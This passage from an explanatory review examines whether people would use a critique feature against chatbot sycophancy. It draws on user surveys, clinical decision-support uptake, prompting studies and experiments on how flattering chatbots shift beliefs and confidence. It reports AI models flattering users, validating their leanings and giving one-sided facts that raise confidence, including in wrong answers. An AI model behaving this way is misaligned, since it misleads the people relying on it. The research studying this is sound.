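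Although the participants were angry, only a small share of them searched for arguments for just one side. More than half of the prompts were neutral, because participants expected ChatGPT to be sycophantic and were trying to keep it from agreeing with them. More than half of ChatGPT's answers were ambivalent. This is the most encouraging evidence that people can guard against sycophancy without a special feature, but the study had only 50 participants, all sceptical of one technology, and people tend to be more careful when somebody is watching.

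Participants also did little to check ChatGPT's answers. Half asked it for sources but barely skimmed them, and only a few compared its answers with other sources. They felt calmer and more confirmed in their views after the conversation. Their view of the benefits of nuclear power had improved somewhat after the video and was still at that level six weeks later, so the conversation neither reversed that change nor added to it.

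In the remaining study in the ChatGPT project, researchers gave 970 people answers that supported their political views, opposed them or balanced the two sides. People rated the opposing answers as the least credible, and after reading them they looked for more information that agreed with their views. If the man's assistant replies only with reasons to stay in his job, he may distrust the reply and ask for reasons to leave.

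In the older experiments in Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, a challenge did not make people more biased on average, which gives some reason to doubt that it generally does. Politics may be a special case, or people may find it easier to ask a chatbot for reassurance than to choose another article from a researcher's list. The low rating for opposing answers also implies that balanced ones seemed more credible. This favours placing an objection inside an answer where the user's own reasons are treated seriously. But someone who has just pressed a button for criticism might be more forgiving than these participants, who did not choose which answer they received.

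People who were more willing to accept that they might be wrong, a trait called intellectual humility, were more open to information whether or not it agreed with them. Neither a strong wish for firm answers nor the conditions that varied how people reasoned had a consistent relationship with how one-sided people were. Telling users to think harder before they choose may therefore do little.

### What people say they want

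Surveys seem to show far more appetite for disagreement than the experiments do. The survey that Tech and Social Cohesion cited comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that consults people in many countries about AI. In its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 77.4% of users agreed that an AI should correct people who discuss "inaccurate topics" or show them other points of view. The survey and a companion study together involved more than 2,000 people.

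Tech and Social Cohesion reported this as a wish that AI did a better job of providing such viewpoints. The original statement is weaker because it doesn't compare what AI should do with what it does now, so someone content with today's chatbots could agree with it. It also concerns only inaccuracy. A person can want a chatbot to correct the claim that vaccines contain microchips without wanting it to question their decision to resign, which isn't a matter of accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project itself omits the inaccuracy condition when it lists the result among its main findings.

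The statement is also about users in general, so respondents may have been thinking of other people. Another part of the survey suggests that they want more intervention for others than for themselves. If a friend were in a mental health crisis, 30.1% wanted a human to review the friend's conversation with the chatbot and reach out. For a crisis of their own, the most common choice was an automatic referral to a hotline (38.9%), and 12.9% thought the company should do nothing. A crisis raises privacy questions that an ordinary objection doesn't, but people might similarly support chatbots challenging users in general and still find it unwelcome when a chatbot challenges them.

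Other answers fit the experiments better. "Validation and understanding" was a main benefit of AI for 37% of users, which is close to the reason people gave Ibrahim and colleagues for choosing the sycophantic chatbot. Only 4.8% said that AI made them doubt their important beliefs, compared with 13.9% for social media. This could be because chatbots agree too readily, but people also use the two for different purposes, and social media exposes them to hostile strangers. Most users (61.3%) felt that they had complete control, or a lot of it, over the direction and tone of their conversations, so they may see little need for a button that changes the direction of the conversation.

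The survey also hints that the people who most need their beliefs challenged are the least likely to want it. People more prone to delusional thinking were more likely to ask AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). They were also more likely to feel patronised by AI's support and suspicious of it, so even people who seek agreement from AI may not fully trust it.

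Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar contrast between what people say they want and what they choose. They asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be when discussing a personal situation, either with an AI or with someone close to them. People cared much less about emotional support from an AI than from a person (d = 0.77), but valued information about equally from both. Yet most of the 500 people who tried all three chatbot styles picked the one that made them feel understood, even though the survey answers suggested that a clear, impartial chatbot would do well. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. People may not know how much they will enjoy being understood by a chatbot until it happens.

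The survey answers may still describe what people would endorse on reflection. Someone can sincerely want to eat less sugar and still take the cake. But it would be unwise to forecast use of a critique feature from these answers, just as it would be to forecast use of a broader-search button from the 84% who told Leung and Urminsky they were interested in one.

### Choosing an assistant and pressing a button

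Most of this evidence is about which assistant people choose, while critique on request usually adds one feature to an assistant they already have. People who choose a challenging chatbot have to accept its manner in every conversation, even when they want comfort or a quick answer. With a critique button, they can keep an agreeable assistant and ask for objections only when they want them, such as before signing a lease. So people who turned down Ibrahim's challenging chatbot might still use a critique button now and then, and the share who would use one could be higher than the fifth to a quarter who chose the chatbot.

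These results also don't predict how often people would use a critique button, because a button requires more initiative. Ibrahim's participants had to make one choice, immediately after trying every option. Users of a button have to notice it, remember what it does and decide to press it each time it would help. As a hypothetical example, if one user in five chose a challenging assistant and all users talked equally often, 20% of conversations would include a challenge. If three users in five pressed a critique button, but each did so in only one conversation out of 20, the figure would be 3%. The button would reach three times as many people but produce far fewer critiques. Those fewer critiques could still be worth more if people asked for them before important decisions, such as resigning from a job.

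The two choices also come at different times. A person can choose an assistant's style before having a conclusion to defend, and that choice applies to later decisions. With a button, the person chooses only after the conclusion is on the screen with ten reasons in its favour, when the older experiments on commitment suggest people are less willing to look at the other side. The man might accept a challenging assistant in January, when he is happy in his job, and still ignore the button in June.

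Choosing an assistant's style in advance also has a weakness, because people can undo the choice. If a challenging assistant later annoys them, they can switch back to an agreeable one in a few seconds and keep it for good. Someone who presses a button for a single critique and dislikes it has lost only a minute, and can try again at the next decision.

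## How often people use optional aids, and who uses them

Experiments in which people choose a chatbot once can't show how often they would press a critique button. Medicine has a longer record of optional help. Doctors have for decades had software that can advise them on a patient, and patients facing hard choices have had booklets, videos and websites. Researchers have counted how many doctors and patients used these aids.

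### Advice that doctors have to look up

Clinical decision support systems use a patient's details to produce advice for the doctor or nurse. For example, a system might identify a high risk of heart disease and recommend a drug. Some systems show advice automatically while the doctor is working. Others show it only when the doctor looks for it, which makes them a medical version of critique on request.

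Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. They counted a system as a success if it significantly improved what clinicians did. The success rate was 75% for systems that gave advice automatically and zero for systems that clinicians had to seek out.

"None" sounds decisive, but it describes very few trials. Across all the systems, the success rate was 68%. If a share $a$ of the systems were automatic, and the rest all failed, then

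$$0.75a = 0.68, \qquad a \approx 0.91$$

so only about 9% of the systems, or six or seven of them, left it to clinicians to look. Even if such systems really succeeded 30% of the time, seven trials would all fail about once in 12 tries ($0.7^7 \approx 0.08$). The review is good evidence that automatic advice works better, but it can't show that advice on request never works.

The trials also measured whether care improved. A system can fail to improve care because clinicians never open it or because its advice doesn't help them. Kawamoto and colleagues emphasized effort most, concluding that a good system must make it as easy as possible for clinicians to receive advice and act on it. Wording critiques more strongly made little difference.

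By contrast, a later and larger analysis of 162 trials by Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, found that automatic advice did not predict success after adjusting for other features. Systems that put advice inside the electronic record had much lower odds of success than other systems (odds ratio 0.37), perhaps because clinicians see so many messages there that they stop reading them (alert fatigue).

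Both analyses compare different systems in different clinics, so some other difference between them could explain either result. A better test is a single trial that gives some clinicians advice automatically and lets others ask for it. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) found three such trials with usable figures. Clinicians followed recommended practice more often when the advice was automatic, by a median of 22.2 percentage points. In one study that recorded whether clinicians looked at the advice, automatic delivery raised access by 11 points.

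Van de Velde and colleagues rate their certainty about the 22-point figure as low, because there were few trials and the researchers couldn't adjust for pre-existing differences. Still, this is the most direct comparison, and its result is consistent with Kawamoto and colleagues' findings. It is less clear whether the extra adherence helped patients, since the features in the review made little or no difference to patients' health overall.

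### Counting clinicians, patients and occasions

In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) combined 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore and estimated overall uptake at 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

That average mixes three ways that studies counted use. Among clinicians, 65.6% had used the system. Clinicians had used it for 32.9% of patients. For single events, such as alerts a clinician could respond to, the figure was 26.1%.

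The first figure is so much higher because it includes every clinician who opened the system even once during a trial, and trials lasted ten months on average. If all three figures described the same clinicians, and everyone had the same number of chances to use the system, those who ever used it would have done so about 40% of the time (26.1 divided by 65.6). This estimate is rough because few studies measured use in more than one way and the figure for events is very uncertain (8.2% to 58.3%). A company could truthfully report that two thirds of its users had tried a critique button even if users ignored it three times out of four.

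The 34% figure is probably too high an estimate of how often people would use a critique button. It includes advice that appeared automatically and that clinicians could dismiss, so use of purely on-request systems may be lower. Only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified reported uptake, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that researchers were more likely to report it when it was high. Developers of the systems also helped write 48 of the 55 studies, and Roshanov and colleagues found that developers' own trials were more likely to show a benefit.

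Clinicians may be more likely than chatbot users to consult an optional aid, because employers can train them and they have a professional duty to get the answer right. But they also make the same kind of decision many times a week, so they may consult it less because they feel they know what it would tell them. A chatbot user deciding whether to resign is unlikely to have made that decision often enough to feel the same way.

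Kouri and colleagues tested 52 features and found two that predicted uptake. Clinicians used a system more when its designers had checked the quality of the patient data behind it, and when the designers had dealt with other obstacles to the behaviour they wanted, such as the cost of a drug. Automatic delivery was among the 52 features but was not in the final model. The analysis was exploratory, but the result about obstacles is plausible. A doctor has little reason to open a tool that recommends a drug the patient can't afford, and the man who wants to quit has little reason to request advice about savings if his salary leaves nothing to save.

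### Booklets and videos for patients

A patient decision aid describes the treatment options and the benefits and harms of each, so that the patient can weigh them. The man's position is more like a patient's than a doctor's, because the decision is personal and may come only once.

Many patients don't look at these aids even when they have them. *Coaching patients in the use of decision and communication aids* cites earlier reports of viewing rates of 25% and of 38% to 44%. In the programme it describes, 68% of patients watched the videos and 82% read the booklets. Many of these patients had an appointment with an intern who would help them list questions for their doctor. The appointments are a plausible reason for the higher figures, since they gave patients a deadline and a use for what they read, but the programmes were different and the patients may have differed too.

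In other cases, patients don't use an aid because they are never given one. *Introducing Decision Aids into Routine Prostate Cancer Care in The Netherlands* follows 33 hospitals, each of which adopted one of three aids. Of the eligible patients, 40% received one, but the share ranged from under 10% at some hospitals to over 80% at others. Among the 1,033 patients who answered a survey, fewer than 10% had experienced the barriers the researchers listed, though respondents preferred short aids and paper ones to an elaborate website.

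*Implementation of a cystic fibrosis lung transplant referral patient decision aid* supports a similar conclusion. At 15 clinics, 18 of the 62 patients who were considering a transplant referral (29%) had used the aid in the previous year. Researchers then helped the clinics build it into their routine, and use rose to 58 of 68 patients (85%) in the first year and 54 of 59 (92%) in the second. The starting figure came from a survey of the clinics and the later ones from logs, which may account for part of the rise. Even so, patients' interest in transplants is very unlikely to have tripled within a year, so most patients had probably been willing to use the aid all along.

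Low use of a critique feature could have the same explanation. If a company puts the feature three menus deep, how many people use it depends more on how easy it is to find than on how they feel about criticism.

### Picking a stronger AI model by hand

Few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models when they had to select them from a menu. These models work through a problem before they answer, which makes them slower but better at hard questions. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, software that chose a model for each question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among paid Plus subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted these figures and took them to show how few people had used the menu to upgrade.

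Altman's figures are shares of users on a given day. Someone who picked a reasoning model once a month would count on only about one day in 30, so the share who had ever picked one must have been higher. The figures also come from just after the launch, when people may have been trying out the new model, and from the company that wanted the router to look good. But an at least sevenfold rise within days is too large to explain by curiosity alone. Many people who had not picked a reasoning model evidently had questions that the router classified as hard enough for one.

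OpenAI later removed the router for most of them. In its release notes of 11 December 2025, it said it was ending automatic switching for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could still use a reasoning model, but they again had to select it manually. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, gives two likely reasons for the change. Reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run, and a source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because some answers took minutes. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard experience.

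A default can therefore raise use several times over and still fail as a product. Users probably objected to the wait, since they had no reason to object to a better answer. An automatic critique could fail for the same reason if it takes an extra minute, but might avoid the problem if it arrives with the answer.

Users also have more reason to choose a reasoning model than a critique, because they expect it to give them a better version of the answer they wanted. If fewer than one free user in 100 picked a reasoning model on a given day, it would be surprising if more of them picked a mode for challenging their beliefs, unless the company made that mode much easier to find.

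### What people type

People can type a request for criticism without needing a button for it, so records of what they type are another measure of demand.

*Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a nationally representative sample of 937 American adults recruited in November 2024. Each person used ChatGPT to prepare for an imaginary discussion of a topic such as immigration, Covid vaccines or artificial sweeteners. The researchers looked in their prompts for eight techniques based on OpenAI's advice to users, such as asking for sources, giving the model a role or requesting step-by-step reasoning.

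Xue and colleagues report that 19.1% of users tried at least one technique. That is 179 of all 937 recruits, but only 747 recruits supplied a conversation that the researchers could analyse, so 24% is a fairer figure. The techniques appeared in 6.2% of prompts. Xue and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier analysis of Google's Bard, which found signs of such techniques in fewer than 6% of real prompts.

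Asking for sources is the technique closest to checking an answer. Of the 747 users, 7.2% did it at least once, and 1.6% of prompts included such a request. About half of the German nuclear sceptics asked for sources, but they were angry and under observation. Most Americans in this study had less reason to be suspicious.

The study's eight techniques didn't include asking for the other side, so it can't show how many people did. One participant did, asking ChatGPT to take the perspective of someone against immigration. Another, who loved the sweetener stevia, instead wanted convincing material on how awful artificial sweeteners are.

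Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring requests for other perspectives in *LLMs as Oracles*. They sorted personal questions, which have no agreed right answer, by whether the user wanted a verdict or help with thinking. The table applies their categories to the man's decision.

| What the user wants to do | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Understand someone | "Why do I keep putting off resigning?" | "What are common reasons for putting off a resignation?" |
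| Judge what is right | "Is it selfish to quit now?" | "How might different people see my quitting now?" |
| Choose what to do | "Should I quit in June?" | "What could I do instead of quitting in June?" |
| Express something | "Write a message telling my wife I'm quitting." | "Make my message to my wife gentler." |

The researchers applied this scheme to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and to ThoughtTrace, a smaller set that 1,058 people produced in 2026. They also had 52 Americans run their own chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, through a tool that labelled each one. A language model did the sorting, and in a test with nine categories it agreed with one human expert 72% of the time and with the other 74%.

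In both public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, people asked for a verdict in over 90% of personal questions about understanding someone or judging what is right. They did so in only 44% of personal questions about what to do in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace. Personal questions made up 18% of the WildChat prompts that passed a first filter and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts.

People seem quite used to asking for other options, but they rarely ask for other ways to see things. A designer could therefore add a button that offers other options, which might attract people who would never press one that offers other opinions. For someone thinking of quitting his job, the options could include keeping it until he has saved six months' rent.

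But people who ask for a verdict aren't necessarily avoiding criticism. Cheng and colleagues count "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" as a request for a verdict, and someone who types that may sincerely want to know. The wording even makes it easy for the model to say that they are. The person has asked for one answer rather than a range of views to weigh, so they rely on that answer being honest. A sycophantic model can reassure them even when their question is self-critical.

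Asking for a verdict may also be becoming more common. Among the 52 donors' personal questions, the odds that a given person would ask for one rose by about 40% a year. These requests stayed roughly level as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because the donors asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often. WildChat showed no overall change, but it covers only 14 months.

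A chatbot that challenges people doesn't seem to teach them to ask more open questions. Cheng and colleagues reexamined the messages from Ibrahim's three-week study and found that requests for a verdict made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging chatbot, 5.4% to the sycophantic one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The differences are small. Possibly, people whose chatbot keeps disagreeing eventually want it to say plainly what they should do.

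### People misjudge how often they ask

Before the 52 donors saw the results, they ranked the ways they used AI. Asking for different perspectives on what is right came second in their ranking but second to last in their actual messages. Asking the AI to make a decision, which they ranked third, was the most common use in their messages. Only 12 donors correctly named their most common use.

People may have understood the categories differently from how the software applied them, which could explain some of this. But after seeing a report of their results with examples from their own conversations, 92% agreed that it was accurate. One participant was surprised to learn that 66% of their requests had been for the AI to say what to think or do.

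This is another reason to distrust surveys about critique features. Some of the people who told Leung and Urminsky they were interested in a "Search Broadly" button may have believed they already searched broadly. People who think they regularly ask for other perspectives will also see no need for a button that supplies them.

The donors did not seem opposed to help with thinking. When the researchers asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. But they had just looked at charts of their own dependence, which may have made independence sound more attractive. Nineteen said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts, but only three of them planned to change how they prompted it. The study did not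 check whether anyone followed through.

### Who uses optional aids

A company that offers a critique button would need to know who presses it as well as how many do, because the same number of users can benefit by very different amounts. As an invented example, take 1,000 users, of whom 200 habitually question their own plans and 800 don't. Suppose reading a critique improves the decisions of 25% of the 800 but only 5% of the self-questioners, who have mostly thought of the objections already. If 20% of each group press the button, it has 200 users and 42 decisions improve. If 60% of the self-questioners and 10% of the others press it, it still has 200 users, but only 26 decisions improve.

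In Xue and colleagues' study, people with more education and people who leaned towards the Democrats used more prompting techniques. Both differences were clearest for requests about content, which include asking for sources. People who were more familiar with AI made more requests about style, such as asking for a shorter or more conversational answer, but familiarity did not have the same link with requests about content. Teaching people more about AI might therefore improve the style of the answers they get but lead to few extra checks.

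But they also found that people who already knew more about their topic used fewer techniques. If critique features followed the same pattern, they would attract educated people who knew that they didn't know much about the question in front of them, and who could learn a good deal from a critique. The features would miss people who wrongly believe they know the topic well. Likewise, in the ChatGPT project, people higher in intellectual humility were more open to information of either kind.

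In the records that Cheng and colleagues analysed, by contrast, education made no significant difference to how often ThoughtTrace users asked for verdicts. Men asked for verdicts more often than women, people aged 34 and under more often than older people, and people who used AI at least weekly more often than those who used it less. The last result poses a difficulty for a critique button, because frequent users would have the most chances to press it but seem the most inclined to want a verdict rather than a critique.

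People's feelings about AI may also affect whether they ask for its verdict. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner that the researchers presented as either an AI or another participant. The partner was always a language model. Before the conversation, people in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and those with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask it for at least one verdict. People in the AI group asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who believed they were talking to a person. The two partners had different instructions, so their behaviour could explain part of that gap. But people may plausibly treat a machine as a source of answers and a fellow participant as someone to talk things over with.

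Among professionals, aids also spread fastest with those who already accept the idea behind them. *Views of general practice staff* reports on a decision aid for type 2 diabetes in 17 practices. Practices that favoured involving patients in decisions used the aid in full with 50% of patients, and the others with 25%. The exact figures are unreliable because only three practices did not favour involving patients.

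### Dislike, effort, ignorance and forgetting

Suppose a company adds a critique button to its assistant and finds that people press it in 2% of conversations. That rate alone wouldn't show that people don't want criticism. A user might leave the button alone because he hates being contradicted, is too tired to read more text, doesn't know what the button does, or used it once, found it useful and then forgot about it.

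The diabetes study separated two of these causes. In practices where staff disliked the aid's content or disagreed with it, they used it in full with 25% of patients, compared with 52% elsewhere. Views on how much time it took were not linked to use. So dislike seems to have been more of an obstacle than effort in these practices, although only four practices objected to the content. A shorter version would have done little for staff who needed an aid they agreed with, or a good reason to change their minds.

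When users dislike a chatbot's critiques, the remedy is to improve the critiques. A bigger button won't get users to ask for objections more often if they find them generic or condescending, and a reminder may annoy them further. But experiments by Dorison and colleagues suggest that when people dislike criticism mainly because they expect it to be worse than it is, telling them so can help.

Effort looks more important for the on-request systems in hospitals and for ChatGPT's reasoning models, where use rose several-fold once the router chose the model for people. Removing steps can increase use in such cases even if nobody's attitude changes. But waiting is also a form of effort, and the router added a wait that some users apparently minded more than choosing a model.

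Some people may also not use a feature because they don't know it exists. According to The Decoder, most ChatGPT users don't know that there are different models, and many who do can't tell which one suits their question. Others may know about a feature but not see that they need it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one neutral and one that steered the user in some way, for example through exaggerated agreement. People readily noticed bias, intrusions on privacy and unsupported agreement. They often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement.

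Announcing the feature tells people that it exists, but it doesn't help them recognize flattery. Someone who mistakes flattery for good manners can read a notice about a critique button and reasonably decide that it is for other people. An example from their own conversation might convince them, as it did many of Cheng's donors. One donor said that asking AI for help in working things out had "never felt like an option". That donor sounds like someone who would have pressed a button if there had been one on the screen, which is more hopeful than if they had disliked the idea.

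However, a minority of the people in Shi and colleagues' study accepted or even preferred flattering, steering answers after recognising them, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. These users' behaviour partly reflects preference, though it looks like ignorance in the usage figures.

Forgetting is the hardest cause to detect in usage records, which look the same whether a person forgot the button or decided against using it. Comparing how many users have ever pressed the button with how many return to it can help a little. If few have ever pressed it, the rest probably don't know about it or feel put off before trying it. If many have pressed it once but few return, those who stopped may have disliked the critique, found it too much work or forgotten about the button, and the company would have to ask them which. People who rated the critique highly and never came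 back are the most likely to have forgotten.

The reasons can also change as a tool ages. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, reviewed 67 papers on hospital systems. A system's usefulness and its fit with people's work mattered at every stage. Clinicians' own habits, confidence and experience came up more after the first six months, and by the fifth year they had found ways to work around the system's faults. A company that studied its critique button only in the month after launch would learn a lot about users not knowing the button exists, but very little about users forgetting it.

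People may be more likely to forget optional aids when they face big decisions. One of Cheng's donors reported that when they were stressed or facing a major choice, they asked AI to decide, and that they went back to working things out alone once life returned to normal. This is one person's account, but if others do the same, people will use a critique button least during stress and major decisions, when it could help them most.

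An appointment helped patients read their booklets, and the man could arrange something similar for himself. If he told his assistant in a calm week to list the objections whenever he asks for help with a resignation letter, he would have to remember to ask for them only once.

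## What AI agreement and unrequested AI disagreement do to beliefs

If people seldom ask AI for criticism, the effect of its ordinary answers on their beliefs matters a lot. Du's four-step loop predicts that people will leave a chatbot surer of what they already believed. If the loop is right, the man who never presses a critique button moves closer to quitting with each conversation. If ordinary answers already make him a little less inclined to quit, the button matters less.

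### Surer of the wrong answer

Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical account of sycophancy with a version of Wason's number puzzle. They asked 557 people to guess a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, and gave 2-4-6 as the first example. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. People guessed three times and rated how likely each guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new example before each of the last two guesses.

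The groups differed in how the chatbot picked its examples. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict them might offer 2-8-14. Another chatbot took its examples from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The standard chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
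|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | -20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (standard) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The standard chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. Users of the standard chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. People who saw random examples lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because about 70% of them still hadn't found the rule.

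Random examples also seem to have helped more than deliberate contradiction, possibly because an example chosen to refute one guess may refute little else. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "even numbers in increasing order", which is also wrong. A critique feature could have the same weakness, because it also starts from what the user said. If the man says he is quitting because his manager is unfair, a critique might address the manager's behavior but not his savings. He might learn more from a general account of what happens to people who quit without another job.

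People have little reason to want a rule about even numbers to be true, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can inflate people's confidence even when they have no stake in the conclusion. It doesn't show how much larger the effect is when they do. It also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using the standard chatbot was worse than using none.

### One-sided facts about politics

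People do have views they want to defend in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used the standard version, some used one instructed to validate their views, and others used one instructed to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

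Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those with the disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of these experiments, the standard chatbot had no effect on political attitudes, and the chatbots instructed to flatter or disagree shifted them only sometimes. The standard version is closest to what people use at home, so the experiments are better evidence of what a company could do to its users' politics than of what today's chatbots do. Cheng et al.'s work on personal conflicts has a similar limit, because of the harsh AI that Tappin objected to.

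In Rathje's third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the topic and others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme and certain attitudes, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

### A flattering chatbot that narrowed disagreement

The largest test of ordinary chatbot advice had the result that the fewest researchers expected. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions came from economics and neighbouring fields, and included investing money, estimating a tax bill and judging a public policy. In one, people had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but had a 10% chance of getting lost on the way.

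People first reported which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or sending little. They then made some decisions straight away and others after talking to a chatbot, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, for two and a half to four minutes. If chatbots entrench people, talking to one should make those who leaned towards generosity send even more and those who leaned the other way send even less.

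The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with users more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the two sides closer together. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and talking to one reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of these were at least marginally significant. The only marginally significant result in the other direction was for how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

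In tasks with a correct answer, the conversations also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence alone wouldn't show that people chose better, since two people can both move towards a mistake. People became more confident in their choices too, which suggests that rising confidence after a chat isn't always a bad sign.

If 62% of the points supported the user, the other 38% opposed him, though nobody had asked for criticism. In older selective-exposure experiments, people offered a balanced menu chose opposing material about a third of the time, so an ordinary flattering chatbot gave people about as much opposition as they might have chosen for themselves. The comparison is loose, because a point in a short answer contains much less than an article, but it suggests that ordinary answers are a larger source of criticism than any button described in the previous section.

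The 38% figure may not apply to the man, however. Participants started from an editable, ready-made message that described the decision and which way they leaned, so the chatbot was free to discuss both sides. But the man asks for help explaining to his wife why quitting is right, and a chatbot that simply does what he asks will mention few objections.

### What more flattery did

Each participant also used a version of the chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The share of its points supporting that choice rose to 77%, with the rest opposing it, and the convergence almost disappeared. Choices ended up 0.03 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. This version was more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, and even it didn't push people apart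 on average. But it removed the benefit of ordinary advice, which leaves people worse off if they would otherwise have received that advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected it to make people's choices diverge, and only 10% predicted as much convergence as occurred. The researchers had just read an explanation of sycophancy in the survey, which may have made them think of its dangers. Even so, computer scientists and economists made much the same mistake, so the intuition that flattery entrenches people seems widespread among experts.

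Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its slant. In the earlier calculation, the man's confidence rose from 60% to 92% because he took three arguments for quitting at face value. If he knows that the chatbot would find three arguments for any plan he favoured, they tell him nothing and he stays at 60%. He can even learn from a biased answer. Suppose the chatbot usually gives five points for a good plan and three against, and an even split is twice as common for bad plans as for good ones. An even split then changes his odds from 1.5 to 0.75:

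$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.75}{1.75} \approx 43\%$$

His confidence falls to 43%, even though half the answer supported his plan. A chatbot that is more flattering than those he is used to can still mislead him, because he will take six points in favor and two against as a sign that his plan is unusually good.

This explanation fits several other results. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. People also converged more when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing points. Convergence didn't depend on how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked them, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. Supporting points also didn't seem to make the objections easier to accept. But apart from the comparison between the two versions of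 the chatbot, this evidence is correlational, and nobody observed people making the allowance.

This may also explain why Batista and Griffiths's results were more discouraging. A reader can tell that "you've clearly thought this through" is flattery, but 8-10-12 looks like neutral evidence, so people had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had chosen it to suit them. Similarly, the man is more likely to discount praise of his courage than a list of accurate statistics that omits the worst ones.

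### Whether users want still more agreement

People did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, a preference that could have undone this result. After each conversation, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that the researchers would act on the choice for a few of them. About 65% said yes. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic version again, a marginally significant difference, and rated it very slightly less useful and enjoyable. The other models, which came from 17 companies, did not trend towards more sycophancy after 2024.

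Two differences between the experiments may explain why most people in Ibrahim's chose the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery, and people may like the ordinary amount but not want more. Their participants were also solving problems about money and policy, whereas Ibrahim's wanted personal advice. People in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were more keen to consult the chatbot about problems that were complicated or had a correct answer, and less keen to consult it about moral decisions.

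Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity is at stake, such as in politics and conflict between groups. The conversations they studied were also short, with only one for each decision. Someone who discusses his resignation with a chatbot every evening for a month gives it many more chances to narrow the subject in the way Du predicts.

The claim that AI amplifies motivated reasoning is plausible for chatbots instructed to agree, and for users who ask one-sided questions about things they care about. But for ordinary advice on ordinary decisions, the best experiment is evidence against it.

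### When the AI argues back

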